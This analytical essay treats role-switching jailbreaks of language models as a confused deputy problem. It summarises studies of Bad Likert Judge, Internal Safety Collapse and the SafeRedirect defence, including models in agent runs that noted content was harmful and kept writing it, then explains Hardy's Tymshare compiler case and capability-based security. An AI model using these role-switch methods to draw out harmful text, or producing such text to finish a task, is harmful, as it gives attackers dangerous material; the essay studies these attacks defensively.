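# Role-switching attacks on language models as a confused deputy problem

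## Language models as judges and as generators

A role-switching attack gives a language model one job and uses that job to get text the model would refuse to write if asked directly. In the attack known as Bad Likert Judge, for instance, the attacker asks the model to score harmful text and gets harmful text that the model wrote itself. The confused deputy, a security problem described in 1988, occurs when a program misuses one master's authority on behalf of another. It is not settled whether role-switching attacks are a case of this problem, since published work applies the idea mainly to AI agents that operate tools. The answer depends a good deal on how a model comes to judge or to write.

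### One set of weights, two jobs

A large language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted so that a computer can use them to predict, piece by piece, how a text continues. Everything the model does is a continuation of this kind. It can continue half a letter by writing the other half, or continue a whole letter, a marking scheme and a request for a score by writing a number.

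A language model acts as a generator when it writes text for a user, and as a judge when it scores, labels or compares texts. The judge's output is called a verdict, and the job a model is doing at a given moment is its task role. Usually only the prompt determines this role. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used one model, Qwen3-30B, both to reword requests so that they sounded more persuasive and to score other models' answers. In another part of the study, the model under attack answered requests, reworded them, and checked its own answers for refusals, with no change to its weights.

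Some judges have weights of their own. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four models that developers had trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe. These included Meta's Llama Guard 3 and a judge built by further training Llama 2, a general-purpose text generator.

The meaning of "judge" varies a little. A checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) distinguishes a model that evaluates other models' output from one that annotates text from elsewhere; both are judges in the sense above. In studies of attacks, the word can also refer to a human reader or a simple search for key phrases.

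### Refusal training, and why a judge needs an exception

A model trained only to continue text has no particular tendency to decline anything. Developers add this tendency through refusal training. They show the model answers that turn down certain requests, or reward it for producing them, until declining such requests becomes the likely continuation. Some companies publish the rules they train towards. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's rulebook as a target for training and evaluation, with a small number of hard rules that neither users nor developers can override. It also acknowledges that training cannot cover every situation, and that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

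Refusal training changes what a model tends to write, but the model may well keep the ability to write the rest. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open model, 100 times each. For half of the requests, their model judge counted at least one answer as a success. The 50% figure is uncertain because some of the answers were incoherent and there is no accuracy check on that particular judge. It does suggest that a single refusal is weak evidence that the model can't produce the text. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) expresses a similar idea in terms of computer security, where "privilege" normally means permission to do something on a system. It defines a language model's privilege as the model's willingness to use abilities that it has but that training taught it to withhold.

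A language model that judges text cannot follow the same rule as one that generates it. A company that uses a model to moderate a forum, for example, needs it to read threats and slurs and distinguish them from heated argument. A model that refused whenever it was given such text, or that could not explain its verdict, would be useless for moderation.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) addresses this with an exception. The model should comply with limited requests to translate, summarise, classify or otherwise transform restricted or sensitive text supplied by the user, even if it should not write that text unprompted. The reasoning is that a user who already has the text gains little from having it transformed, and that content moderation and annotation are legitimate uses that depend on such transformations. But the model may only output material drawn from the user's input. It should not fill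 in missing parts or refine dangerous details, and it should not supply new disallowed material even for research. OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not list this exception among the changes.

The exception depends on whether the user supplied the text or the model added it. Either may contain harmful words. A role-switching attack targets this distinction by starting with a permitted judging task and ending with the model generating new material.

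Judging also takes some understanding of how harmful text could be used. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety test in which judges score each answer from 0 to 2 on two scales. "Legitimization" measures whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and "enablement" measures whether it helps anyone carry out the act. Background knowledge scores 1 on enablement, and specific, reusable information that materially advances the harm scores 2. The scales are independent, so an answer that condemns a crime can still score 2 on enablement. To apply this scheme, a judge must be able to tell working instructions from vague ones, which is at least part of the ability needed to write working instructions.

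### Two meanings of "role"

The word "role" has a second, older meaning in chat systems, where a message role is the tag that marks where a piece of text came from. In OpenAI's format, the system tag marks messages from OpenAI itself. Other tags mark text from the developer of an application, the user, the assistant (the model's own output) and tools such as a web browser. Many models also produce reasoning before the answer, and systems mark this reasoning separately. The application sets the tag, which affects how much weight the model should give to instructions in the message.

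Suppose a teacher gives a model a pupil's essay on volcanoes and asks for a mark out of ten, then in the next message asks for a new essay on the same subject. Both requests carry the user tag and both replies carry the assistant tag, so the message roles stay the same even though the model's task role has changed from judging to generating.

A message in OpenAI's format has fields for its role, recipient, content, settings and whether it ends the turn, but none for the task. The model has to infer the task from the wording, so a program that inspected only the tags would not detect the teacher's switch from marking to writing.

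### Where judges work

People cannot read enough model output to check it all by hand, so developers have handed much of the reading to models. The safety benchmark that Maple and colleagues build on has more than 24,000 test prompts in each language it supports. In the set of answers they used to check their judges, nine people labelled a trial batch of 40, and one person then labelled the remaining 819.

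One use of judges is to measure how often a model breaks the rules. The judge reads the model's answers to test prompts and decides which ones break them, and the totals become the model's published score. Judges do the same in automated red-teaming, where one program searches for attacks on another and uses the judge's decisions to track which attempts worked as it goes.

Live services also use judges as safety classifiers, models whose verdicts determine whether the service blocks a prompt or an answer. Eiras and colleagues treat measurement and live filtering as the two parts of how organisations protect their systems, and note that both depend on the quality of the judge.

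The remaining use is in training, where developers use the verdicts of a model, called a reward judge, as the reward for training another model or the same one. Outputs that the judge scores highly then become more common. A judge's mistake in a benchmark produces a wrong number, and a safety classifier's mistake can let one harmful answer through, but a reward judge that repeatedly makes the same mistake can teach it to the model being trained.

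### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it learned to refuse in safety training. Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data but treats as an instruction. People confuse the two terms often enough that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) published a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing".

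Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, define a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by its method. A jailbreak attacks the model's own safety training to obtain content that the training forbids. An injection overrides the instructions of an application or a user. An attack can be both, or only one. Getting a translation tool to output computer code is an injection but not a jailbreak, because nobody trained the model to refuse to write code. A role-play request that draws forbidden content from a model running without any application instructions is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there were no instructions to override.

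The attacker in a jailbreak is typically the user, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out, whereas in indirect prompt injection someone else hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model later reads. Damianakis and Psounis also count direct injection, in which the user types the overriding text, so under their wider definition the attacker's identity is not enough to distinguish prompt injection from a jailbreak.

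By their test, a user who leads a bare model from scoring harmful text to writing it has carried out a jailbreak but not an injection. If a company has deployed the model with instructions to return only scores, the same attack is both a jailbreak and an injection. The classification of a role-switching attack therefore depends on whose instructions the model was working under.

### Attack success rate

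Researchers report how well an attack works as its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that an evaluator counts as successful. Maple and colleagues compute it over answers:

attack success rate = (answers under attack judged to break the rules) ÷ (answers under attack evaluated)

Other studies count requests, and score a request as a success if any one of several answers passes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which grows to about 60% over 90 attempts although the attack itself is no better. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one method had 392 answers per request to choose from and the other had one.

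The evaluator in the definition is usually another language model. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), for example, assesses how well other safeguards hold up by using Llama Guard 3, itself a safety classifier, to label the answers. Three people check a subset of its labels.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the evaluator. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that passes requests through less widely used languages. A search for refusal phrases put its success rate at 96.0%, a trained classifier at 62.7% and a Qwen3-30B judge at 2.7%. The three procedures did not always score the same answer, so not all of the gap is disagreement over what counts as success. But much of the gap arises from replies that only translate the request back into English, as 31 of the 50 final answers from one model did. Such a reply contains neither a refusal nor harmful help, so the phrase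 search recorded it as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues think the model probably took translation to be the task, which would make this an accidental change of task role.

Chouldechova and colleagues work out what a judge's mistakes do to the measured rate. Let *α* be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, then:

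measured rate = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

In their example, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. For one model, the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, which gives a measured rate of 60%. For the other, those figures are 76% and 16%, which gives a measured rate of 46%. The models would appear to differ in safety when only the judge's errors on their answers differ.

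Real judges make errors on this scale. Measured against human labels, the judges that Maple and colleagues chose passed 16.4% of rule-breaking answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as rule-breaking. Those error rates cannot hold across the whole benchmark. By the formula, they would produce a measured rate of at least 37.9% even for a perfectly safe model, but the benchmark's overall figure under attack was 18.65%. Perhaps the full set contains more plain refusals, which are easy to label. A judge's error rate on one collection of answers poorly predicts its error rate on another, so any success rate for a role-switching attack is uncertain if a model judge scored it.

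### Two ways for a judge to fail

An attacker can get a model acting as a judge to write material it should only score. The harm comes from that text, whether or not the accompanying scores are accurate. The attacker exploits the judge's permission to handle harmful material to make the model generate it.

A judge can also fail without writing anything harmful, when the text it is scoring controls the verdict. Whoever wrote that text, or controls the model that wrote it, can then influence a decision that was supposed to be about the text. Eiras and colleagues altered harmful answers while leaving the harmful content in place. One of their four safety judges, the most accurate on unaltered answers, rated every harmful answer in the test as safe.

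## Attacks that turn an evaluator into a generator

Bad Likert Judge is an early role-switching attack. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published it on 31 December 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Unit 42 Warns Developers of Technique That Bypasses LLM Guardrails*. A Likert scale is a rating scale that surveys use to record how strongly people agree with a statement. The attacker first asks the model to score texts for harmfulness on such a scale, then asks it to write its own examples to illustrate the scale. The highest-scoring example can be the harmful text that the attacker wanted.

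Unit 42 reasons that a model that can score harm must have learned what harmful text contains, and that an indirect request for this knowledge may not trigger a refusal. The experiment measures only how often the model produces harmful text, so it doesn't test this explanation.

### Before and after the attack

Unit 42 put together 1,440 cases and ran them on six leading models, which it left unnamed to avoid giving a false impression of particular companies. The cases covered eight categories: hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, indiscriminate weapons, illegal activities, malware, and system prompt leakage, in which a model reveals its hidden instructions. The testers first sent each request directly and then used the attack. They used another language model to determine which answers counted as successes.

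The table gives the average attack success rate over the eight categories. Unit 42 published the averages under attack, and the other columns are calculated from its results for each category.

| Model | Direct requests | Under attack | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.0% | 81% | 81 |
| Model 2 | 0.8% | 72% | 71 |
| Model 3 | 3.3% | 73% | 70 |
| Model 4 | 2.5% | 74% | 72 |
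| Model 5 | 5.0% | 32% | 27 |
| Model 6 | 52.0% | 77% | 25 |
| Average | 10.6% | 68% | 58 |

The two small rises have different causes. Model 6 already answered many harmful requests without an attack, which left less room for an increase. Model 5 resisted the attack in most categories but not all. Its rate under attack was 11% for illegal activities but 93% for hate.

System prompt leakage was the exception to the pattern. The attack raised Model 1's rate in that category from 0% to 100% but left the other five models at 0%. Those five replied only with generalities, such as saying they had learned from a broad range of data. Perhaps this is because invented hate speech is as harmful as real hate speech, but a model that invents a system prompt doesn't reveal its own.

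### Two figures that don't add up

Unit 42's summary gives the average rise as more than 60%, but the body of the article gives it as over 75 percentage points. The second figure can't be right. Model 6 had a published success rate of 59.4% on direct requests, which alone adds almost 10 points to the six-model baseline average. A 75-point rise would need an average of about 85% under attack, and probably no model except Model 6 got that high. SC Media's *New LLM jailbreak uses models’ evaluation skills against them* gives the average under attack as 71.6%.

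The smaller claim is correct if it means percentage points and excludes system prompt leakage. Unit 42's main chart shows 87.6% for Model 6, while the results by category average 77%. Excluding the 0% result for system prompt leakage explains the difference. (The 52.0% in the table is the 59.4% figure recalculated to include that category.) Without system prompt leakage, the average rise is about 63 points.

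The figure for content filters, a kind of safety classifier, has a similar error. Unit 42 reports that filters cut the success rate by an average of 89.2 percentage points, but the highest rate without filters was 87.6%, so no model's rate could have fallen that far. SC Media reports the cut as 89.2%, which makes sense as a relative reduction and would leave roughly 8% of attempts succeeding.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

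On answers that Unit 42 had labelled by hand, its evaluator identified 83% of the successful attacks and was right about 85% of the answers it marked as successful. Direct requests scored 0% in most categories for five of the six models, so the evaluator evidently rarely mistakes a plain refusal for a success. It probably errs on the longer, more ambiguous answers that the attack produces.

The more serious problem is that the two conditions differ in more than the judging. The attack takes at least two turns, and the testers sometimes added one or two more to get a fuller answer, while the baseline consisted of plain requests. Nguyen and colleagues recommend matching the number of responses when comparing jailbreaks. Some of the rise that Unit 42 measured may come from the extra turns, but its figures don't show how much.

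In January 2025 Unit 42 tried the attack on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* reports high success rates without giving numbers, and shows examples, including a phishing email.

### Jobs that need harmful data

Someone who builds a safety classifier has to test it on harmful text, and may well ask a model to supply some. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents*, studied programming jobs that a model can't finish without writing such text. They define Internal Safety Collapse by two conditions:

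- The model refuses a direct request for the text.
- While working on the job, the model infers from the program and its feedback that the text is necessary, and writes it without refusing.

The instruction to the model can be ordinary because the job itself requires harmful text. Wu and colleagues still count their method as adversarial because they designed the jobs to draw out content that models refuse to write on request.

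This attack differs slightly from Bad Likert Judge because the model acts as a programmer rather than a judge. In jobs that involve a classifier, it writes the material that a separate judge will score.

Wu and colleagues built 53 of these tasks across eight disciplines, including computational biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Five of the tasks are in AI safety and machine learning. They kept a task only if at least one of five open models refused to produce the harmful content when asked directly but produced it within five attempts at the task. Every model they then evaluated failed in at least one configuration, which is less surprising because each task had already worked on at least one model. They say the tasks do not estimate how often the failure happens in ordinary use.

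The main measurements combined three of the machine-learning tasks with 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, and tested them on four models. The tasks were testing a safety classifier, a toxic-comment classifier, and a program that detects outliers. GPT-4o scored the results from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The new method's success rate in a chat averaged 92%, compared with 51% for the strongest of 14 existing prompt-based jailbreaks. The gap was widest on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the new method reached 88% and none of the older ones exceeded about 12%.

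The size of the advantage depends on the evaluator. Wu and colleagues also ran the answers through Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, which flagged 94% of those from the new method. But Qwen3Guard labelled answers harmful much more readily than GPT-4o did, and by its labels the strongest older attack, one based on persuasion, averaged 65%. The lead therefore shrinks from about 41 points to 29, which is still large. The new method's rate hardly changes between evaluators, unlike that of the translation attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

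### Chat and agent

The same models also did the jobs as agents, which meant that they could open files, run the program and revise their work after an error. Averaged over the three tasks, the success rates were:

| Model | Chat | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.7% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 96.7% | 74.3% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that a model in a chat receives the whole task at once, including the harmful part, and so is more likely to refuse. An agent encounters the harmful part gradually and may accept the conclusion because its own reasoning produced it. They base this on one model whose reasoning they could read. In some of that reasoning, the model identified the content as harmful but continued anyway.

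I̶t would explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse as an agent.

 The explanation predicts the same for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1, however, and their rates fell by about 17 and 22 points.

A low success rate doesn't always reflect caution, either. Qwen 2.5-14B, an older open model, wrote the harmful data in 22% of attempts at the safety-classifier task, and in 96% after seeing one completed example. It probably lacked the skill to do the task unaided, although the example also gave it harmful text to imitate.

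Wu and colleagues keep a public record of cases, which now covers 62 models, including Claude Fable 5. These are individual cases, so they show that newer models can fail this way, but not how often they do.

### Giving the model permission to fail

If models write harmful text because they are trying to finish a task, telling them they may leave it unfinished might help. *SafeRedirect* (Pan, Wu and Yao, 2026) tested this idea by adding an instruction to the system message that applies when a task calls for harmful samples. The instruction permits the model to let the task fail, gives it a fixed refusal to return, and tells it to leave out the harmful data.

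SafeRedirect was tested on seven models with the same three kinds of task and 100 requests for each. On average, the models produced the most harmful grade of content in 71.2% of trials with no defence and 8.0% with SafeRedirect. A general reminder to check requests for harm lowered the rate only to 55.0%. Results varied widely between models. With SafeRedirect, the rate fell from 58.7% to zero for GPT-5.2, but was still 26.7% for MiniMax M2.7 and 17.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

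Pan and colleagues then tested which parts of the instruction mattered. Removing the permission to fail raised the rate from 4.0% to 49.3% on Grok 4.1 Fast and from 3.0% to 19.3% on Kimi K2.5, which fits the idea that pressure to finish is part of the cause. When they kept the permission but replaced the description of testing and validation work with a general reference to harmful content, Grok's rate rose to 90.3%, about the same as with no defence, so the model apparently also had to recognise the particular situation. The defence helped less against other kinds of attack. One that injects earlier dialogue still succeeded 31% of the time on Grok, down from 41%.

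The instruction covers any request for harmful samples for testing, so a model following it would also refuse a developer who has a real classifier to test. Pan and colleagues aimed to leave harmless requests unaffected, but their experiments address four questions that all concern attacks or the design of the defence. It is therefore unclear how much the defence hinders legitimate work.

The SafeRedirect tests also covered only single exchanges. This matters because Wu and colleagues found that the general safety reminder reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate to 23% in a chat, but the rate returned to 92% when the model worked as an agent. SafeRedirect works differently, so it may hold up better, but nobody can infer that from single-exchange results.

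The two studies disagree about how vulnerable some models are before any defence is added. On the toxic-comment task, Wu and colleagues report a success rate of 82% for GPT-5.2 in a chat, while Pan and colleagues report 20% with no defence. Both drew their 100 requests from the same benchmark and counted only responses with the top harmfulness score as successes. But they used different judge models, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1, and different procedures for selecting the text to score, and their task prompts may also have differed. The fall from 71.2% to 8.0% is more informative than either number alone, because Pan and colleagues measured both in the same way.

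### Harmful text that the user supplies

A model can also produce harmful text when a user supplies some and asks it to do a harmless-sounding task with it. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) paired 1,357 harmful texts with nine harmless tasks and gave every pair to nine models. The tasks include translation, summarising and story writing, but not judging.

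Translation produced harmful output most often, in 51.2% of cases on average. Averaged over all nine tasks, the rate ranged from 4.3% for Llama 3 to 44.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.2 had a rate of 35.5%, compared with 21.7% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Responses were labeled using OpenAI's moderation classifier, whose labels matched human labels about 81% of the time on a sample of 600. The same classifier was used to select the harmful texts, so the results probably apply mainly to the kinds of harm it detects well.

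How to interpret the translation figure depends on the rule one thinks a model should follow. An accurate translation of a harmful text is also harmful, so a model can pass only by refusing or by translating badly. Chu and colleagues hold models to the standard of professional translators, citing a code of ethics that requires translators to turn down material that could harm the public. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, by contrast, generally allows a model to translate harmful text that the user already has. Under that rule, many of the 51.2% would not be failures.

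Extending a text is a better test of whether a model adds harmful material, and the average rate for that task was 26.8%. Even these responses stayed close to the user's text, scoring 4.8 out of 5 on a measure of how much an answer draws on its source. The three tasks that relied mainly on the model's own knowledge had the lowest rates, between 7.1% and 14.5%. So although the study is good evidence that models will process harmful text, its evidence that harmless tasks get them to write new harmful text is rather weak.

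In a smaller experiment, Chu and colleagues had six older models translate 94 hateful texts, and people labelled the results. When the prompt told the models to check the text for safety first, five produced harmful translations less than 5% of the time. The rate for the sixth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, fell from 100% to 27.7%. The models' responses nearly always matched their own safety judgments.

Here a judging step made harmful output rarer, whereas in Bad Likert Judge it made harmful output more common. One difference is that the safety check's verdict determines whether the model goes on to translate, while the scores in Bad Likert Judge have no such effect on what the model writes next.

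### Whether the judging matters

All four studies give the model a task that has legitimate uses, and the model produces harmful text while doing it. Judging may be especially effective at causing this, or any task with legitimate uses might work as well. None of the studies makes the comparison needed to find out, which would replace the judging with a task that involves no judging and keep the subject, the number of turns and the evaluator the same.

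Judging may not be necessary. In Deceptive Delight, an earlier attack from Unit 42, models write stories and do no scoring. SC Media reports a 65% success rate after three steps, not far below the 71.6% for Bad Likert Judge, although the figures come from separate tests. Also, 48 of the 53 tasks that Wu and colleagues collected lie outside AI safety and machine learning, so models also write content they would otherwise refuse when the job is, for example, chemical simulation. But Wu and colleagues measured how severe the content was for only three tasks, all of which involve testing a classifier or detector.

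Wu and colleagues came closest to a matched comparison by varying how well harmful data suited the job. GPT-5.2 wrote harmful content in 97% of trials when the job was a real safety-classifier test, 43% when the task was fabricated, and 23% when it was a question-answering task that did not need harmful answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the figures were 98%, 94% and 73%. The job made a large difference to GPT-5.2. But the fabricated and question-answering tasks differed from the real one in other ways besides not involving judging, and the fabricated task was not the same for both models. The test also did not include a real job that needs harmful text for a purpose other than evaluation.

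Wu and colleagues also took 100 cases in which their method had worked and asked directly for a dataset for the same task, without the program or its error messages. The model refused 74 of these requests. The other 26 may not meet the paper's own definition of Internal Safety Collapse, which requires that the model refuse when asked directly. The 74 refused requests still mentioned the testing purpose, so in these cases mentioning an evaluation was not enough to get the text, and the model produced it only when given an unfinished program and feedback showing what was missing.

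## The confused deputy and the capability remedy

In the 1970s, a compiler at Tymshare, a time-sharing company that sold many customers the use of one large computer, also did damage while doing a legitimate job. A compiler translates the code that people write into a form a computer can run. Hardy uses the incident in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) to define the problem in his title. He calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

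### The compiler and the billing file

The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so its engineers had the compiler record statistics in a file called (SYSX)STAT. They gave the compiler a "home files license" so that it could write to files in its own directory.

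SYSX also contained the company's billing records, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. What happened next took four steps:

1. A user learned the name (SYSX)BILL and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file of that name for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had a home files license, and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

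Every permission check worked as designed. The user had permission to run the compiler, and the compiler had permission to write in SYSX.

### Why checking the name doesn't help

The obvious repair is to have the compiler reject bad file names. Hardy considers three versions of this and finds a problem with each:

- The compiler could reject any file outside the user's own directory, but users have good reasons to send output elsewhere.
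- It could reject any file in SYSX. But the debugging code was older than the name SYSX, and someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output there.
- It could reject (SYSX)BILL. But SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

A file name is the same whoever supplies it, so the compiler cannot tell from the name whether that person may write to the file. The compiler could look up the user's permissions, but it would then have to reproduce the operating system's rules exactly. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, he needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. In the mailing-list thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, the security researcher Alan Karp adds, in a reply to Miller (2026), that in many settings letting the deputy know what a requester may access would itself break a policy or a law,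 such as the US rules on health records.

Hardy thinks the debugging code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the licence, although nobody had changed the code. To foresee the problem, the engineers would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file. Even then, he says, it isn't clear what they should have changed.

### Two masters

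Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. The user who ran the compiler gave it permission to write to the user's own files, and Tymshare's licence also let it write in SYSX. The compiler was meant to use the user's permission for debugging output and Tymshare's for statistics, but a request to open a file could not indicate which permission it relied on.

Let *U* be the set of files that the user may write and *L* the set that the licence covers. The operating system approved a request for a file *f* whenever

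*f* ∈ *U* ∪ *L*

The right test was *f* ∈ *U* for debugging output and *f* ∈ *L* for statistics. The billing file was in *L* but not in *U*, so it passed the combined test and would have failed the test for debugging output.

### Switching hats

Tymshare's first repair was a new system call, which is a request from a program to the operating system. The call let the compiler "switch hats", or select one of its two authorities before opening a file. Under the user's authority, a request to open (SYSX)BILL failed, as it should. The compiler could then switch to its own authority to record statistics.

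This solved the original problem, but Hardy reports that some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Some kinds of authority also didn't involve files, and the engineers found no obvious way to generalise the call to cover them. The changes spread through the system.

A program that reads one customer's database, prints a report for another and charges the paper to a third needs at least three sets of permissions, or "hats", and two of them aren't for writing files. The programmer also has to select the right hat before every access, and forgetting once can bring back the original fault.

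### The same request under three regimes

Many systems control files with access lists. Each file has a list of who may use it and how, and the operating system checks the list when a program tries to open it. Hardy leaves it to the reader to show that access lists don't solve the confused deputy problem.

An administrator could protect the billing file by replacing the broad licence with a single entry that lets the compiler write (SYSX)STAT and nothing else in the directory. But a user could still name (SYSX)STAT as the file for debugging output. The compiler has to be on that file's access list to do its job, so the operating system would allow the write and Tymshare would lose its statistics. Hardy warns that a solution must protect STAT too.

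Tyler Close argues in *ACLs don't* (2009) that access lists can't produce correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because information needed for the decision is lost as one party passes a message to another. At Tymshare, for example, the compiler's request to the operating system included no record that the file name had come from the user. Close finds the same error behind cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in.

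Hardy's solution uses capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and permit its use. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. The compiler would use the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output, so it would never need a file name. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass on, and typing its name, "(SYSX)BILL", would not substitute for one.

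Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also called *The Confused Deputy*, show how to do this on Unix. When a program opens a file, it receives a file descriptor, a handle that works only for that file and only for the permitted kinds of access. In the slides, a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the launcher has only the user's permissions, an attempt to open the billing file fails before the compiler is involved.

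| Regime | User chooses BILL | User chooses STAT | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access lists, compiler may write anywhere in SYSX | Overwritten | Overwritten | Any file in SYSX is exposed |
| Access lists, compiler may write only STAT | Refused | Overwritten | Any file the compiler needs is exposed |
| Hats | Refused | Refused | The programmer must select the right hat every time |
| Capabilities | User has nothing to pass | User has nothing to pass | A bug could still send debugging output through the compiler's own capability |

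Hardy and his colleagues had feared that capabilities would take up most of a computer's storage. He reports that their capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms. He had a stake in the comparison, since he worked for Key Logic, the company behind the capability-based operating system KeyKOS. *Not quite a piece of CHERI-cake* (2025) describes more recent uses of capabilities in Google's Fuchsia operating system and in CHERI, a computer architecture that builds them into the hardware.

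### Designation and authority

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses seven properties to compare access lists with three things that people have meant by "capability". Two of these properties matter most for preventing confused deputies.

**No ambient authority** means that a program must select the authority it uses for each access. Authority is ambient when a program uses it without selecting it. Miller and colleagues compare ambient authority to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens if the person approaching is entitled to enter. Ordinary Unix file permissions work this way. A program names a file, and the request succeeds or fails without the program selecting which permission to use.

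**No designation without authority** means that indicating which resource to act on always conveys the authority to use it. Nobody can give a program only a resource's name and leave the program to find the permission.

A program with ambient authority can't keep track of what each of its permissions is for, because it never refers to them individually. Removing ambient authority makes a careful program possible but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose permissions are like physical keys. The compiler could avoid confusion by using its own key only for its own purposes and the user's key for debugging output. But if someone names a door they have no key to, and the compiler tries every key on its ring, it is a confused deputy again.

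If designation always carries authority, this can't happen, because the user can only indicate a file by supplying the permission to use it. This also rules out ambient authority, since designating a resource selects the authority to use it. But ruling out ambient authority doesn't ensure that designation carries authority, as the keys show. Similarly, with hats, the compiler selects an authority but still receives a bare name from the user and has to match the two correctly.

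Access lists can't combine a reference to a file with permission to use it. The list is attached to the file and identifies users, so a program needs a separate name to refer to the file, and it can pass that name to another program without passing on any permission.

Karp's short definition fits this account closely: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." In his experience, most people accept this readily but take several tries to absorb it. He often meets people who think a bug makes the deputy open the wrong file.

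### Least privilege and separation of duty

Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user should have only the permissions needed for the task, which limits the damage when something goes wrong. The designers of CHERI distinguish this principle from the requirement to select an authority. *Case Study* (2023), which applies CHERI to a small version of Linux, lists least privilege beside a "principle of intentional use", under which software names the privilege it is using instead of drawing implicitly on many available privileges.

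Karp holds that least privilege has nothing to do with the confused deputy. This seems too strong for Hardy's story, since a licence limited to (SYSX)STAT would have saved the billing records. But Karp is right about the underlying problem, because the same trick would still work on the statistics file. This is easier to see in later versions of the story, such as the one Miller and colleagues tell, where the compiler's job includes writing the billing file, so there is no excess permission to remove.

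Separation of duty divides a sensitive action between parties so that no party can complete it alone. Some safe-deposit boxes open only with both the customer's key and the bank's. Tymshare could have required an operator to approve changes to the billing file, and the operator would probably have noticed that the new contents were debugging output. Approval would be impractical for the statistics file, which is updated each time someone runs the compiler. The second party must also check something that the first does not. A second program that approved any write within the compiler's permissions would still have let the debugging output overwrite the billing file.

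Tymshare could instead have split the compiler into a program that compiled code with only the user's authority and a much smaller one that recorded statistics. A user could then no longer direct debugging output into SYSX. But the second program would still get its data from the first, so a user who influenced the first could put false figures in the statistics file without naming it.

### A formal definition

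Whether false figures of this kind count as a confused deputy attack depends on the definition. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk give what they believe is the first formal definition. They study a very small programming language in which a program is a sequence of commands, each running with the authority of some party. Every memory location has an owner, and a command may write to a location only if the command's authority is at least as high as the owner's. They leave one place in the sequence open for the attacker's code.

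In slightly simplified notation, let *E*[*c*] be the whole program with the attacker's code *c* in the open place, and let *A*[*c*] be the attacker's code running alone with the attacker's own authority. Let *E*[*c*](*r*) be the value in location *r* when the program finishes, with memory starting in a fixed state *H*. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if, for every *c* and every location *r* that the attacker wants to change, at least one of these conditions holds:

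- **No control:** *E*[*c*](*r*) = *E*[*c′*](*r*) for every other piece of attacker code *c′*.
- **Direct write:** there is some *c″* for which *A*[*c″*](*r*) = *E*[*c*](*r*).

In words, either the attacker doesn't affect what ends up in the location, or the attacker could have put the same value there without help. This applies only to runs that finish. Hardy's compiler fails both conditions for the billing file, because the debugging output depended on what the user compiled and the user couldn't write to the file directly.

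Rajani and colleagues also prove that, under both access control and capabilities, no command can write to a location above its authority. A confused deputy attack doesn't violate this guarantee, because the deputy is entitled to make the write. A system can therefore enforce every permission and still allow the attack.

### What capabilities don't stop

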